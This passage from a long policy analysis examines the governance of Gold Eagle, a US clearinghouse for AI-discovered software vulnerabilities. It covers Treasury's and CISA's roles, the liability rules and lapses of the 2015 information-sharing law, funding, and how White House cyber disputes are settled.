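The other reading is that CISA remains the operator while Treasury provides political influence. In its August fact sheet, CISA said it was helping to run the clearinghouse. It also sponsors VINCE and runs VINCE-NT, and companies apply to join Gold Eagle through Homeland Security. If a bank reported the libframe flaw, it might have joined at Treasury's urging, but CISA or CERT/CC would probably handle the case, and CISA would probably warn federal agencies.

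The fact sheet is weaker evidence than it looks, because CISA wrote it about its own role while critics were asking why Treasury was in charge. It also covers only the software that receives and sorts reports, and CISA could run that software without controlling the search for flaws or the coordination of repairs.

The operator reading better describes how reports are handled, since CISA appears to do much of the routine work. But CISA has lost the clear lead in bringing government and industry together on vulnerabilities, as the demotion reading holds. Gold Eagle did not cause most of that loss. The administration closed CIPAC 15 months before Trump signed the order, and CISA had already lost nearly a third of its staff by autumn 2025. Those cuts made it easier to give the lead to someone else.

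### Stamos's case for rebuilding CISA

Alex Stamos, Corridor's security chief, thinks the government should have repaired CISA instead of creating Gold Eagle. He told Cybersecurity Dive that Trump had hollowed out the agency Congress chose for this work, ended an important way of working with companies and frozen many of its partnerships with infrastructure operators. He proposed that the government "restaff" CISA and "rebuild the relationships".

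Stamos thinks private companies already handle discovery and repair well, so he argues for CISA mainly on the basis of its role in warning operators and helping them respond. CISA had built many contacts with operators that a new clearinghouse cannot quickly replace.

The main difficulty with Stamos's plan is time. Mullin expected the rebuilding of CISA to take about a year, while the White House announced Gold Eagle six weeks after Trump signed the June order. AI models were already finding flaws faster than maintainers could fix them, so the backlog would have grown while the government waited for CISA to recover. The government can also rebuild CISA while running Gold Eagle, since nothing in the order stops CISA from hiring, and the new software should help its analysts as well as Treasury.

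Some Republicans would add that CISA needs to regain trust before it grows. Utility Dive reported that Andrew Garbarino, chairman of the House Committee on Homeland Security, told a January 2026 hearing that confidence in CISA "erodes" when it does not carry out its mandate with discipline. A company that shared this view might respond more readily to Bessent than to CISA. But the administration also damaged trust by closing CIPAC.

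The reply about time is strong for software but weak for work that needs people, such as calling utilities that have not installed a patch. Treasury does not appear to have hired anyone for such work. It falls to CERT/CC and to CISA, which its parent department says needs 600 more people.

Stamos is right that the shortage of staff and relationships is more serious. But he goes too far in saying there is "no reason to recreate any of this", because even a fully staffed CISA would need better tools for sorting AI-generated reports. The best plan is probably to keep the software and put much more effort into restaffing CISA. Democrats may push for restaffing when they take control of Congress. Maggie Hassan, the New Hampshire senator due to chair the homeland security committee, has called for reversing the cuts, and Thompson has promised to speed up hiring.

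### Evidence that would settle the question

The government could show whether CISA is a contributor or the operator by publishing a few basic facts about Gold Eagle.

| Evidence | Would suggest that CISA is a contributor | Would suggest that CISA is the operator | Known by early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff | Treasury employs or directs the people who check and rank reports | CISA employs or directs them | Government engineers took part in July, but officials have not named their agencies |
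| Budget lines | Treasury pays for the software and analysts | CISA pays for them | The White House says Gold Eagle uses existing resources |
| Signing authority | Treasury approves members, agreements and the final ranking | CISA approves them | Applications go to Homeland Security, but it is unclear who approves them |
| Alerts | Treasury issues warnings about flaws that Gold Eagle handled | CISA issues them | CISA issues alerts about flaws under attack, and Treasury does not appear to have issued any for Gold Eagle |

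Alerts are the easiest of these to observe, but they are poor evidence on their own because CISA issued them long before Gold Eagle existed and would probably keep issuing them whoever controlled the clearinghouse. Staff numbers can also be misleading, because CISA could lend analysts to a project that Treasury directs.

The most informative evidence of CISA's role would be who has signing authority. CISA would be running the clearinghouse in practice if one of its officials could admit a company, approve the ranking of a flaw and close a case without asking Treasury. If those decisions needed Treasury's approval, CISA would be a contributor, even if it supplied most of the staff.

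## The information-sharing law and the money behind the arrangement

The Department of Homeland Security has a legal role in Gold Eagle that does not depend on the June order. The 2015 information-sharing act protects companies from lawsuits over the threat information they send to the government, but generally only if they send it through that department. At the July launch, a senior White House official said the act made Gold Eagle possible. The official said "this effort is fundamentally challenged" unless Congress renewed the act, according to The Record.

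Gold Eagle could probably still operate legally if the act expired. CERT/CC had coordinated disclosures for 27 years before Congress passed the act, and CISA's disclosure programme rests on a different statute. The main danger is that companies would stop sending reports, or never start, because their lawyers thought it too risky.

### Two lapses and a December deadline

Congress originally passed the act for ten years, and it expired on 30 September 2025. Its protections lapsed until 12 November, then again from 31 January to 3 February 2026, according to Bureaucracy Times' *Congress Has Let the Government's Cyber Info-Sharing Law Lapse Twice* (2026). The law firm Wiley Rein's *Congress Reauthorizes CISA 2015 Through September* explains that the February renewal applied retroactively from the original expiry date. The renewal should therefore have restored protection for companies that shared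 information during the gaps, but they could not have known at the time that it would.

That renewal ran to 30 September 2026. A stopgap funding bill then extended the act to 11 December (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Stopgap funding bill temporarily extends key cyber info-sharing law*). In early December the act is still in force but is due to expire within days.

The annual defence bill is the most likely route to a longer renewal this year. The House passed a version on 22 July that would extend the act through 2035. The Senate's version, which failed a procedural vote on 14 July, has no such extension. *Business groups mount fresh campaign for long-term renewal of information sharing law* (Starks, 2026) reported that 35 business groups had asked the negotiators for a ten-year renewal. *Industry groups urge Congress to renew cyber threat-sharing law through defense authorization* (DiMolfetta, 2026)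 reported that banks and utilities want one too. Trump's senior cyber officials also want one, and have asked for an extension without conditions.

The main obstacle to renewal is Rand Paul, the Kentucky Republican who chairs the Senate homeland security committee. According to Roll Call's *Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate* (2026), Paul would support a long-term renewal if it included his amendment to stop officials from pressing social media companies to restrict speech. He objects to CISA's past efforts to influence those companies. Gary Peters, the committee's senior Democrat, accuses him of confusing the agency with the act that shares its initials. Maggie Hassan, the committee's second most senior Democrat, co-sponsored a ten-year extension. A change in the committee's leadership in 2027 could end the deadlock, but the act expires before then.

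The lapses seem to have done less damage than some warnings suggested. The Congressional Research Service's *The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015* (2026) said that companies' exchange of threat information and the market for some security services might "collapse" without the act. But Michael Daniel, who leads the Cyber Threat Alliance, a group of companies that share threat intelligence, told Roll Call in October that he had not seen "too much change", though he thought the uncertainty might have discouraged new organisations from starting to share. The lapses are weak evidence of what would happen if the act expired permanently, because they were short and companies may have expected Congress to restore it.

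Gold Eagle is more exposed than older schemes because it needs newcomers. A company deciding whether to join a new clearinghouse may lack the contracts and habits that a bank has built up over ten years of exchanging threat data with other banks. In November the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, said experts were concerned that uncertainty over liability was a key reason companies hesitated to share information about AI tools, Bureaucracy Times reported.

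### What counts as protected information

The act, in the U.S. Code's *Cybersecurity* (2024) chapter, protects the sharing of "cyber threat indicators" and "defensive measures". The definition of an indicator in the U.S. Code's *Definitions* (2024) covers evidence of an attack, such as the address of a malicious website, and information needed to describe or identify a security vulnerability. A vulnerability is any attribute of hardware, software, a process or a procedure that could help someone defeat a security control. Information about the libframe flaw therefore qualifies even if nobody has exploited it.

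A patch probably counts as a defensive measure, because it prevents or reduces the harm from a known vulnerability. *AI-Driven Vulnerability Sharing* interprets the term this way. The act can therefore cover both the reports that companies send to Gold Eagle and the fixes they receive from it.

The law covers only some of what a company might put in a report. A description of the faulty function and the image that triggers the flaw would qualify, but a map of the bank's whole network might not, unless someone needed it to understand the flaw. The company's purpose in sharing must also be to protect a system or the information on it. Before sending anything, the company must remove personal information that it knows is not directly related to the threat.

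The Congressional Research Service and the Government Accountability Office both note that Congress wrote the act without AI in mind. This has little effect on Gold Eagle's main work, because the definition does not depend on how someone found a flaw. It matters more for attacks on AI models, and Daniel would like new definitions that cover distillation.

The act's current definition of an information system includes industrial control systems, so a flaw in a water plant's control screen should qualify, although the Congressional Research Service says the act does not explicitly cover the technology that controls physical equipment.

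### Why reports go through Homeland Security

The act separates permission to share from protection against lawsuits. Section 1503(c) of its U.S. Code chapter lets a company share a vulnerability with the federal government or another company, whatever other laws say. Section 1505(b) bars lawsuits over that sharing, but it covers sharing with the federal government only if the company follows section 1504(c)(1)(B). That section makes a Department of Homeland Security system the government's route for receiving such information by email, web form or automated link.

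Companies may use other routes, since nothing in the act requires them to use Homeland Security's system (section 1507(f)). The *NonFederal Entity Sharing Guidance April 2024 Update* (2024), from the Departments of Homeland Security and Justice, notes that permission to share applies even where liability protection does not. A company would therefore be allowed to email details of a flaw straight to Treasury, but could lose its protection from lawsuits.

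There are two exceptions. A company that has already shared an indicator may discuss it directly with another agency to describe the threat or develop a defence. A company may also communicate with its federal regulator about a cybersecurity threat. The second exception looks useful for banks, but it might not cover a flaw that nobody has tried to exploit, because the act defines a threat as an action that may harm a system.

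The president can add a second general route by designating another department from a list that includes Treasury. He must certify to Congress at least 30 days beforehand that the new route is necessary and fits that department's mission. Section 2(d) of the June order does not designate Treasury, so unless Trump has designated it separately, Homeland Security remains the only general route with full protection.

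The president may not designate the Department of War as a protected entry point for reports, because the act rules out the Department of Defense, expressly including the NSA. The NSA can still help assess reports.

These rules give the administration a practical reason to share the work. Treasury can lead the clearinghouse under the June order, but companies get full protection only if Homeland Security receives their reports. It is less clear whether Gold Eagle's intake counts as part of Homeland Security's system under the act. The department's established system is Automated Indicator Sharing, which passes threat data directly between computers. The Congressional Research Service says information shared in other ways, such as manual reports, can also be protected where an agreement is in place.

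The answer may depend on the platform. CISA hosts VINCE-NT, so a report sent there at least reaches the right department. Carnegie Mellon, a private university, runs the original VINCE through CERT/CC. A company could argue that a report to CERT/CC is sharing between private parties, for which the act sets no required route, though CERT/CC's government sponsors make that argument less certain. In September Wiley Rein advised companies to consider whether taking part in Gold Eagle qualifies for protection. It suggested that contracts with Gold Eagle could provide some protection if the act did not.

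A report sent through Homeland Security can still reach the military. The department's system must automatically pass indicators to seven departments and offices, including Treasury and the Department of War, and all seven must agree to any controls that could delay this. Fast distribution makes sense for the address of a malicious website, which attackers may abandon within hours. It is riskier for an unpatched flaw, because each extra recipient is another place it could leak from.

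The act limits recipients to using a report mainly for cybersecurity, preventing certain serious harms and prosecuting certain crimes. Using the libframe flaw to break into a foreign ministry's computers does not fit any of these purposes. But section 1507(c) says the act does not affect "authorized law enforcement or intelligence activities", which leaves some room to argue that such use is allowed.

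### A bank reports a flaw in its own systems

Suppose a national bank uses an AI model to check its online banking system and finds that an outsider could get into customers' accounts without a password. The fault is in a login component that the bank bought from a vendor and other banks also use. The bank reports the fault to Gold Eagle through Homeland Security while the act is in force.

The scan carries little legal risk, because the act lets a company monitor its own systems and bars lawsuits over doing so. If a customer sued the bank for telling the government about the flaw, a court would have to dismiss the case. If the vendor sued over a broken confidentiality clause, the outcome would be harder to predict, because the act bars lawsuits over sharing but also leaves existing contracts in force.

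The act does not protect the bank from lawsuits over the flaw itself. If thieves had emptied accounts before the bank found the flaw, customers could sue over the bank's poor security. Sending the report would not waive the bank's legal privilege or trade secret protection, but a court could still order the bank to produce its own records about the login system.

If a journalist asked CISA for the report under the Freedom of Information Act, the federal public-records law, CISA would have to refuse, because the 2015 information-sharing act gives agencies no discretion to release such reports. The act also exempts them from state and local public-records laws.

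*The catch in Trump's new bank cybersecurity hub* (Pape, 2026) reports a cybersecurity lawyer's warning that sending vulnerabilities to Gold Eagle could expose a bank to regulators or lawsuits. Treasury's lead makes this more awkward because the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which charters and supervises national banks, is part of Treasury. The Federal Reserve and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation, which supervise many other banks, are outside the department.

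The Comptroller works under the Treasury Secretary's general direction. But federal banking law bars the Secretary from intervening in cases before the OCC, including enforcement actions, unless another law specifically allows it. Bessent therefore could not order the OCC to punish the bank, although that rule does not stop Treasury from passing the bank's report to the OCC.

The 2015 information-sharing act addresses this risk by restricting how supervisors use reports, not whether they may see them. Section 1504(d)(5)(D) of the U.S. Code chapter bars federal, state and local governments from using a shared report to regulate a company's lawful activities, including through enforcement, so an OCC examiner could not cite the bank's report as grounds for penalising lawful conduct.

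This protection has gaps. It may not cover a bank whose login system already broke a security rule, because the bank's conduct might then not be lawful. Regulators with specific powers over cybersecurity may also use reports to inform new rules, so several reports about weak login components could lead to stricter requirements for every bank. An examiner might also find the same flaw in an ordinary inspection and act on it, and the bank would struggle to prove that its own report had alerted the examiner. Treasury could remove much of this doubt by publicly promising to keep individual reports from OCC examiners.

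The bank's protection also depends on how and when it sends a report. A report sent before the law lapses stays protected, but the law firm Mayer Brown (2025) warned during the first lapse that losing these protections could discourage sharing. The provisions on public records and supervisors do not mention Homeland Security's system, so they probably also cover a report sent straight to Treasury.

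| Risk to the bank | Report sent through Homeland Security | Report emailed straight to Treasury | Report sent during a lapse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lawsuit over sharing the report | Protected | Probably unprotected, unless an exception applies | Unprotected, unless Congress renews the act retroactively |
| Lawsuit over the flaw itself | Unprotected | Unprotected | Unprotected |
| Public-records request | Exempt | Probably exempt | Only other laws' exemptions could apply |
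| Use of the report in enforcement | Restricted | Probably restricted | The act does not restrict it |

If attackers had already used the flaw, the bank would also have to check whether it must report the incident under requirements separate from Gold Eagle. A 2022 law requires certain infrastructure companies to report cyber incidents and ransom payments to the government. CISA missed the October 2025 deadline for its rule implementing the law, and the White House has been reviewing the rule since 1 October 2026.

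The act could also help the bank cooperate with its competitors. Gold Eagle is supposed to stop several teams from scanning the same software, but rival banks might worry that dividing up this work would break antitrust law. The act exempts companies from antitrust law when they exchange indicators of cyber threats or help each other deal with those threats, though it doesn't exempt price-fixing or the sharing of customer lists. The act gives Treasury no power to demand reports in return for warnings.

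### Who pays for Gold Eagle

CISA's stopgap funding also ends on 11 December, so if Congress fails to act, some of the work on reports could stop on the same day that companies lose their protection.

The June order provided no money. In July the Congressional Research Service noted that Treasury had not specifically requested funding for the clearinghouse for fiscal 2027, which began on 1 October 2026. It was unclear how the government would pay for the work. Timing may explain the missing request, since departments usually prepare their budgets many months ahead and Anthropic announced Mythos only in April. Congress may still have provided money later.

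Stopgap bills usually continue the previous year's funding and bar agencies from starting new activities. Gold Eagle began in July, during fiscal 2026, so such a ban should not stop it. But expanding the clearinghouse much would be hard with only the previous year's funding.

Running Gold Eagle on existing resources also means taking staff and money from other work, some of which has already been reduced. Daniel told Roll Call that CISA was sending fewer alerts and that NIST was now adding details to only some of the vulnerabilities it lists. He blamed lower "staffing and dollars". Operators use both services to decide what to patch, a decision Gold Eagle should make easier.

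CISA probably pays for much of the platform. It sponsors VINCE, hosts VINCE-NT and has partly funded CERT/CC's disclosure research. Who paid for the new intake software is less clear. Carnegie Mellon's institute, which the Department of War sponsors, helped build it, but the White House's phrase "existing authorities and resources" does not identify a budget.

Treasury might be able to pay the institute through the Economy Act, a general law that lets one federal agency buy services from another. Treasury could pay the Department of War, which could order the work under its contract with Carnegie Mellon. That could answer K&L Gates's question about the legal route, but Treasury would still need money that Congress had provided for a suitable purpose. The grants that the June order directed OMB to look for would not meet that need, because they are for tools that detect vulnerabilities.

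Treasury has no budget of its own for the clearinghouse, so it depends on departments it does not control. If CISA reduced its support for VINCE, Bessent would have to find replacement money or persuade Homeland Security to reverse the cut. A separate budget line would give Treasury more control and let Congress see how much of the money went to software and how much to analysts, whom CERT/CC already lacks.

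## How the White House divides cyber authority and settles disputes

If Treasury and CISA disagreed about who should pay for VINCE, the National Cyber Director would be the natural person to bring them together. The director could call a meeting, give an opinion and take the matter to the president, but could not make either of them pay.

### The director's powers

Congress created the office because earlier arrangements had not lasted. Presidents had relied on a White House cybersecurity coordinator, a post that Trump's first administration abolished in 2018. Two years later the Cyberspace Solarium Commission, a panel set up to improve the country's cyber defences, recommended replacing it with one established by law.

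The resulting statute, 6 U.S.C. 1500, makes the director the president's principal adviser on cybersecurity policy and strategy. The director leads the coordination of national strategy, checks how well agencies carry it out and helps plan the government's response to major attacks. The director also reviews departments' annual budget proposals and tells department heads whether the proposals fit the strategy.

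A Cabinet secretary can ignore that advice. The statute leaves the powers of department heads as they were, and it gives the director no authority to direct criminal investigations, military operations or intelligence work. The White House drug policy director has more power over budgets, because departments must submit their drug-control budgets to that director, who can refuse to certify them.

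The cyber office is also small. Frazier (2026) reports in *AI Cyber Risks Are Testing the Office Built to Coordinate Them* that the president's budget would keep it at 85 full-time staff and cut its funding by $3 million. In November, Sabin (2026) noted in *Trump's cyber leadership shake-up comes at a critical moment* that news reports had since described the office as shrinking. Thomas Lind, its head of policy, left in June and joined OpenAI in October.

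### Frazier's argument about Mythos

Kevin Frazier, who directs a programme on AI and law at the University of Texas, published his article on the day Trump signed the June order, but wrote it while the May draft was still shelved. He argues that Mythos was the kind of problem Congress created the office to handle. The model affected banks, hospitals, intelligence agencies and software companies at once, so someone in the White House needed to follow its effects on all of them. Yet Bessent drove the response instead of Cairncross.

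Cairncross's reported caution puzzled Frazier, because during his confirmation Cairncross had called for a "robust information exchange" between government and companies, roughly what the May draft proposed. Cairncross had told senators that he had no technical background in cybersecurity, but Chris Inglis, the first director, endorsed him and the Senate confirmed him by a wide margin.

Frazier blames the statute for part of the trouble. He cites John Costello and Mark Montgomery, who wrote when the office was new that it had many duties but few powers of its own, so a director's influence would depend on being close to the president and having his trust.

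He proposes that the president fund more technical experts, and that Congress give the director "primary responsibility" for national cyber strategy and real authority over what agencies spend on cybersecurity. He models the change in the director's legal position on the US trade representative. The State Department led trade negotiations until Congress created a separate trade office in 1962, and that office gained money, duties and legal standing over the next two decades.

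Gold Eagle supports Frazier's diagnosis. The clearinghouse has to coordinate several departments and hundreds of companies, and coordination is the director's statutory job. But the June order gives the director only a right to be consulted.

In practice, Cairncross had more influence than the text suggests. Matishak reported that Cairncross's office played a part in the order, and Cairncross presented Gold Eagle to the press in July. Some of his influence may have come from working in the White House, where he could speak for the whole administration. A director with the president's support can therefore do more than the consulting role implies, but the role is a fair guide to a director's influence without that support.

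Frazier's remedies might not have changed the outcome. With 85 people, the director's office could not have run a clearinghouse, so another agency would have had to do the work anyway. More budget authority would have given the director little control over Gold Eagle, which has no budget line of its own. And Trump could have put the director in charge under existing law by writing the order differently.

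The trade representative is also a less encouraging model than Frazier suggests. In 2025 Bessent led the American side in trade talks with China, although the law gives primary responsibility for trade policy to the trade representative, Jamieson Greer, who worked alongside him. A stronger legal title would help a director competing with someone of equal standing, but it would probably help less against a Treasury Secretary whom the president wanted involved.

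### A task force and a change of director

On 4 October Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force, an AI task force named after his preferred term for the technology. Geller (2026) reports in *White House AI task force faces expertise, partnership challenges* that its job is to "coordinate the federal government's engagement" with AI companies, critical infrastructure organisations and civil society groups. Jay Clayton, who became Director of National Intelligence in August, leads it. Geller found no sign that CISA is involved.

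The task force overlaps with Gold Eagle because both depend on voluntary work with AI companies and infrastructure operators. A company with a new model that finds flaws might now hear from Treasury about the clearinghouse and from Clayton about everything else. The administration does not appear to have explained how Treasury and Clayton divide contact with companies.

Reporters disagreed over whether Cairncross left amicably on 19 November or Stephen Miller, Trump's new chief of staff, pushed him out over his credentials. Hanson (2026), in *Trump replaces cyber chief after week of Tech Chaos*, traces the account of Miller's role to two White House officials. Other explanations soon appeared:

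- The White House fired him after a run of technology failures, according to the sources of DiMolfetta (2026), in *White House fires cyber director in wake of outages, sources say*. The failures had grounded flights nationwide and disrupted Microsoft Outlook and the NSA's classified network.
- He lost favour while clashing with other officials over AI security, as Geller (2026), in *National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross leaving the government*, reported.
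- Miller was removing people loyal to his predecessor, Susie Wiles. This comes from Raw Story's *Stephen Miller 'cleaning house' while Trump shames his latest casualty* (2026), which relays a Politico report.

Cairncross was probably forced out, since several reporters heard this separately, some from White House officials. One source said Trump "fully supported" the firing, according to *Kirsten Davies replaces Cairncross as US national cyber director* (Stanciuc, 2026). The reason is less certain. His lack of technical training does not by itself explain the timing, because he acknowledged it before the Senate confirmed him and then held the job for more than a year. Miller's arrival and the outages explain the timing better. Officials said they had no evidence that a coordinated attack caused the outages, but someone still had to answer for them in public.

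Clayton was already doing part of that work. On 18 November, the day before Cairncross left, Clayton told lawmakers that the outages seemed to come from unrelated technical problems and system upgrades, Isenstadt and Curi reported.

Kirsten Davies had to step down as acting national cyber director after four days because a nominee for the permanent job cannot also fill it temporarily, according to Starks (2026) in *Kirsten Davies to become national cyber director nominee*. She stayed in the office as a senior adviser. Clayton now leads the intelligence community, the AI task force and the cyber office.

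A former CISA official told Sabin that this could give Clayton more influence over cybersecurity and concentrate authority in the White House. A senior administration official replied that Clayton intends to serve only until the Senate confirms Davies, and that his other jobs already overlap with cybersecurity. Confirmation could take some time, and from January Davies will need Democratic votes.

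On 25 November the administration announced in the White House's *President Trump Unleashes Whole-of-Government Effort to Protect America’s Critical Infrastructure* (2026) that teams working on cyber policy and operations will move under the National Security Council and the Homeland Security Council. Cabinet members advise the president on national and homeland security through these two bodies. The director's office will become part of the new structure. The announcement gave no completion date, according to IANS's *White House plans cyber overhaul, expands hiring* (2026).

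Trump cannot abolish the director's office this way, because it exists by statute, but he can decide whom its staff work with and which meetings settle policy. If the councils' staff run those meetings, a confirmed director could remain principal adviser in title but be less involved in the decisions.

### What changed for Gold Eagle

The autumn changes do not appear to have moved control of Gold Eagle. The November announcement listed it among continuing programmes, and IANS reported no change of lead agency.

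The announcement described the programme's purpose more broadly, as coordinating the search for vulnerabilities across critical infrastructure and expanding companies' access to advanced AI models. Section 2(d) does not mention access to models, which the June order covers separately in section 3. Officials may have joined the two projects, or someone may only have summarised them in one sentence.

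The clearest practical change is that the White House exempted CISA from federal hiring limits. It said the agency had added more than 200 people in essential jobs, with more than 400 to follow. Some of these new staff could work on vulnerability reports, which would help Gold Eagle more than another reorganisation would.

Clayton's appointment also means that, while he is acting director, intelligence officials lead both the director's office and the NSA, two of the three bodies that advise Treasury. A researcher who already worries about the NSA seeing unpatched vulnerabilities could reasonably worry more when the White House's cyber coordinator is also the country's top intelligence official. The order's text has not changed, however, and Clayton may have little interest in individual flaws.

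### How a dispute would be settled

Suppose Gold Eagle's engineers can help with only one flaw this week. CISA wants them to fix one in libframe, because water plants use it, while Treasury wants them to fix one in payment software. The June order has no procedure for settling the disagreement.

Clayton could bring the two sides together and recommend an answer. If Bessent refused it, Markwayne Mullin, the Secretary of Homeland Security, could argue CISA's case to him as an equal. The dispute would normally go next to the National Security Council's committees, which pass unresolved issues from specialists to deputy secretaries, then to Cabinet members and finally to the president. Bessent has an advantage there because the Treasury Secretary is a member of the council by law, while the director of CISA is not and would depend on Mullin to represent the agency.

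Few arguments about a single patch would get that far. CISA would more likely publish its own warning about libframe while Treasury called the banks. Each can act without the other's permission, so many disagreements could end with the two agencies setting different priorities and nobody formally deciding which was right. Work would continue, but maintainers and small utilities would have to decide which request to answer first.

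Larger disputes have sometimes bypassed the normal process. In the best-documented case, Trump postponed the order in May after hearing objections from outside the government. According to Frazier, neither Bessent nor Cairncross was told in advance. The episode is a poor guide to routine disputes over Gold Eagle, but it suggests that a formal lead role offers limited protection when someone else takes objections to the president.

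The November reorganisation could improve this if officials regularly use the councils to settle cyber disputes. It would then matter less which official Trump had last spoken to. It is too early to tell whether this will happen, because the reorganisation has no completion date and there is only an acting director.

### How earlier presidents divided the work

Gold Eagle departs from two older systems, both of which assigned roles by the type of work or the industry involved.

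President Barack Obama signed Presidential Policy Directive 41 (PPD-41) in July 2016 to settle who does what after a serious cyberattack. It divided the federal response into three parts:

- The Justice Department, through the FBI, leads the investigation and the pursuit of the attackers.
- The Department of Homeland Security leads technical help for victims, including fixing vulnerabilities and finding others at risk. CISA later inherited this work.
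- The Office of the Director of National Intelligence leads intelligence support.

For a major incident, the lead agencies form a coordination group, which the relevant sector agency can join. Like the June order, the directive left each agency's legal powers unchanged, but it set up a standing group under the National Security Council to resolve issues the agencies could not settle themselves.

The FBI, CISA and the Office of the Director of National Intelligence used this arrangement, with support from the NSA, in December 2020, after Russian spies entered government networks, including Treasury's, through software made by SolarWinds.

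If attackers used the libframe flaw to shut down a water plant, PPD-41's division of work would be easy to apply. The FBI would look for the attackers, CISA would help the plant recover and warn other plants, and intelligence officials would assess who was responsible. No department would lead everything. Section 2(d) instead has Treasury lead the scanning, checking and repairs, without dividing them by skill.

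PPD-41 deals with attacks that have already happened, so it did not cover a clearinghouse for undiscovered flaws. Its reasoning would still have favoured CISA, because most of Gold Eagle's work resembles the technical help that the directive assigned to Homeland Security. But the directive's approach has several agencies each lead a part, which leaves no one responsible if the parts do not fit together. Having Treasury alone in the lead could make accountability clearer, but only if the public knew that Treasury made the decisions.

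The second system is the network of sector risk management agencies, covering 16 sectors. For example, the Environmental Protection Agency is responsible for water, and the Department of Health and Human Services is responsible for hospitals. A 2024 memorandum by President Joe Biden named CISA the national coordinator. In March 2025 Trump ordered a review of the memorandum and related policies.

A flaw in libframe will almost always affect more than one sector. Previously, CISA would have coordinated the response, and Treasury would have helped it reach the banks. Gold Eagle reverses those roles. Treasury, which is responsible for the financial sector, leads the work across all sectors, and CISA advises. CISA was never in charge of everything, since the FBI led investigations and each sector had its own department. But neither older system gave a reason to choose Treasury to lead a clearinghouse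 for every industry.

### A rule or a series of separate choices

White House spokesperson Liz Huston described the administration's method as a "whole-of-government approach" when Sabin asked about the November changes. The phrase explains why many agencies take part, but not how officials choose which one leads. Other decisions from 2026 show more about how they choose.

Cairncross's office oversaw the writing of the seven-page March cyber strategy, and he was responsible for overseeing how agencies carried it out. This is the ordinary arrangement that the 2021 statute envisages, and no other official seems to have contested it.

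Commerce's action against Anthropic is harder to explain as part of any plan. On 12 June the department's Bureau of Industry and Security, which controls exports of sensitive technology, told the company to suspend access to Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for all foreign nationals. The Brennan Center reported that another company had apparently warned the bureau that foreign adversaries could get around the models' limits on finding vulnerabilities. The directive covered only foreign nationals, but it effectively took the models offline for everyone.

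Ten days earlier, the June order had given Commerce only a consulting role in testing AI models, through NIST, a different part of the department. Commerce acted before the agencies leading the tests could have prepared them. It also restricted some of the strongest tools for finding flaws while Treasury was supposed to be forming a clearinghouse to handle those flaws.

*Trump's cyber chief is leaving before Democrats take over the Senate* (Isenstadt and Curi, 2026) reported that Cairncross then held technical meetings with Anthropic's leaders over the summer. His office was helping to deal with the consequences of a decision that another department had the power to make. The administration later relented, but the public record does not show whether the meetings were the reason or whether the White House had approved the restriction.

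| Decision in 2026 | Who led | Did it need a specific legal power? | Likeliest reason for the choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| February: label Anthropic a supply chain risk | Department of War | Yes | The department claimed the power |
| March: write the cyber strategy | National Cyber Director | No | It was the office's ordinary work |
| June: form Gold Eagle | Treasury | No | Bessent pushed for action |
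| June: set the threshold for covered frontier models | NSA | No | The agency had the technical skill |
| June: set patch deadlines for civilian agencies | CISA | Yes | The statute gives the power to Homeland Security |
| June: restrict foreign access to Anthropic's models | Commerce | Yes | The department controls exports |
| October: lead the Super Intelligence Force | Jay Clayton | No | Trump increasingly relied on Clayton |

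When the government tried to compel someone, the White House had little choice about which department would sign, because by law only certain departments can restrict an export or order civilian agencies to patch their systems. A department can still use its powers unlawfully. The Department of War applied the supply chain label to Anthropic after the company refused to drop contract limits on mass surveillance and fully autonomous weapons, and a federal judge found the label to be an unconstitutional abuse of executive power.

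Trump could choose almost anyone where participation was voluntary. He gave Gold Eagle to a secretary who had pressed for action since April, and the AI task force to an intelligence director he had come to trust. Neither choice followed from the division of work in PPD-41 or the sector system. The NSA's threshold decision is an exception, because technical skill explains it well enough without personal influence.

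The evidence suggests that the president's confidence matters most when no law settles who has authority, as Costello and Montgomery predicted for the director's office. It does not support the idea that authority simply goes to whichever official acts first. Clayton does not appear to have campaigned for the task force, and Cairncross wrote the strategy because that was his job.

Trump's August decision to let private companies take part in government-directed cyber operations against transnational groups, reported by Coker (2026) in *Trump Authorizes Private Sector Participation in Offensive Cyber Operations*, could count for or against this explanation. Critics warned that such attacks could escalate or be blamed on the wrong party. Cairncross was still publicly defending the programme at the end of September, according to Geller (2026) in *National cyber director defends private-sector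 hacking program, urges focus on security basics*, but this does not establish who chose the targets or approved the operations.
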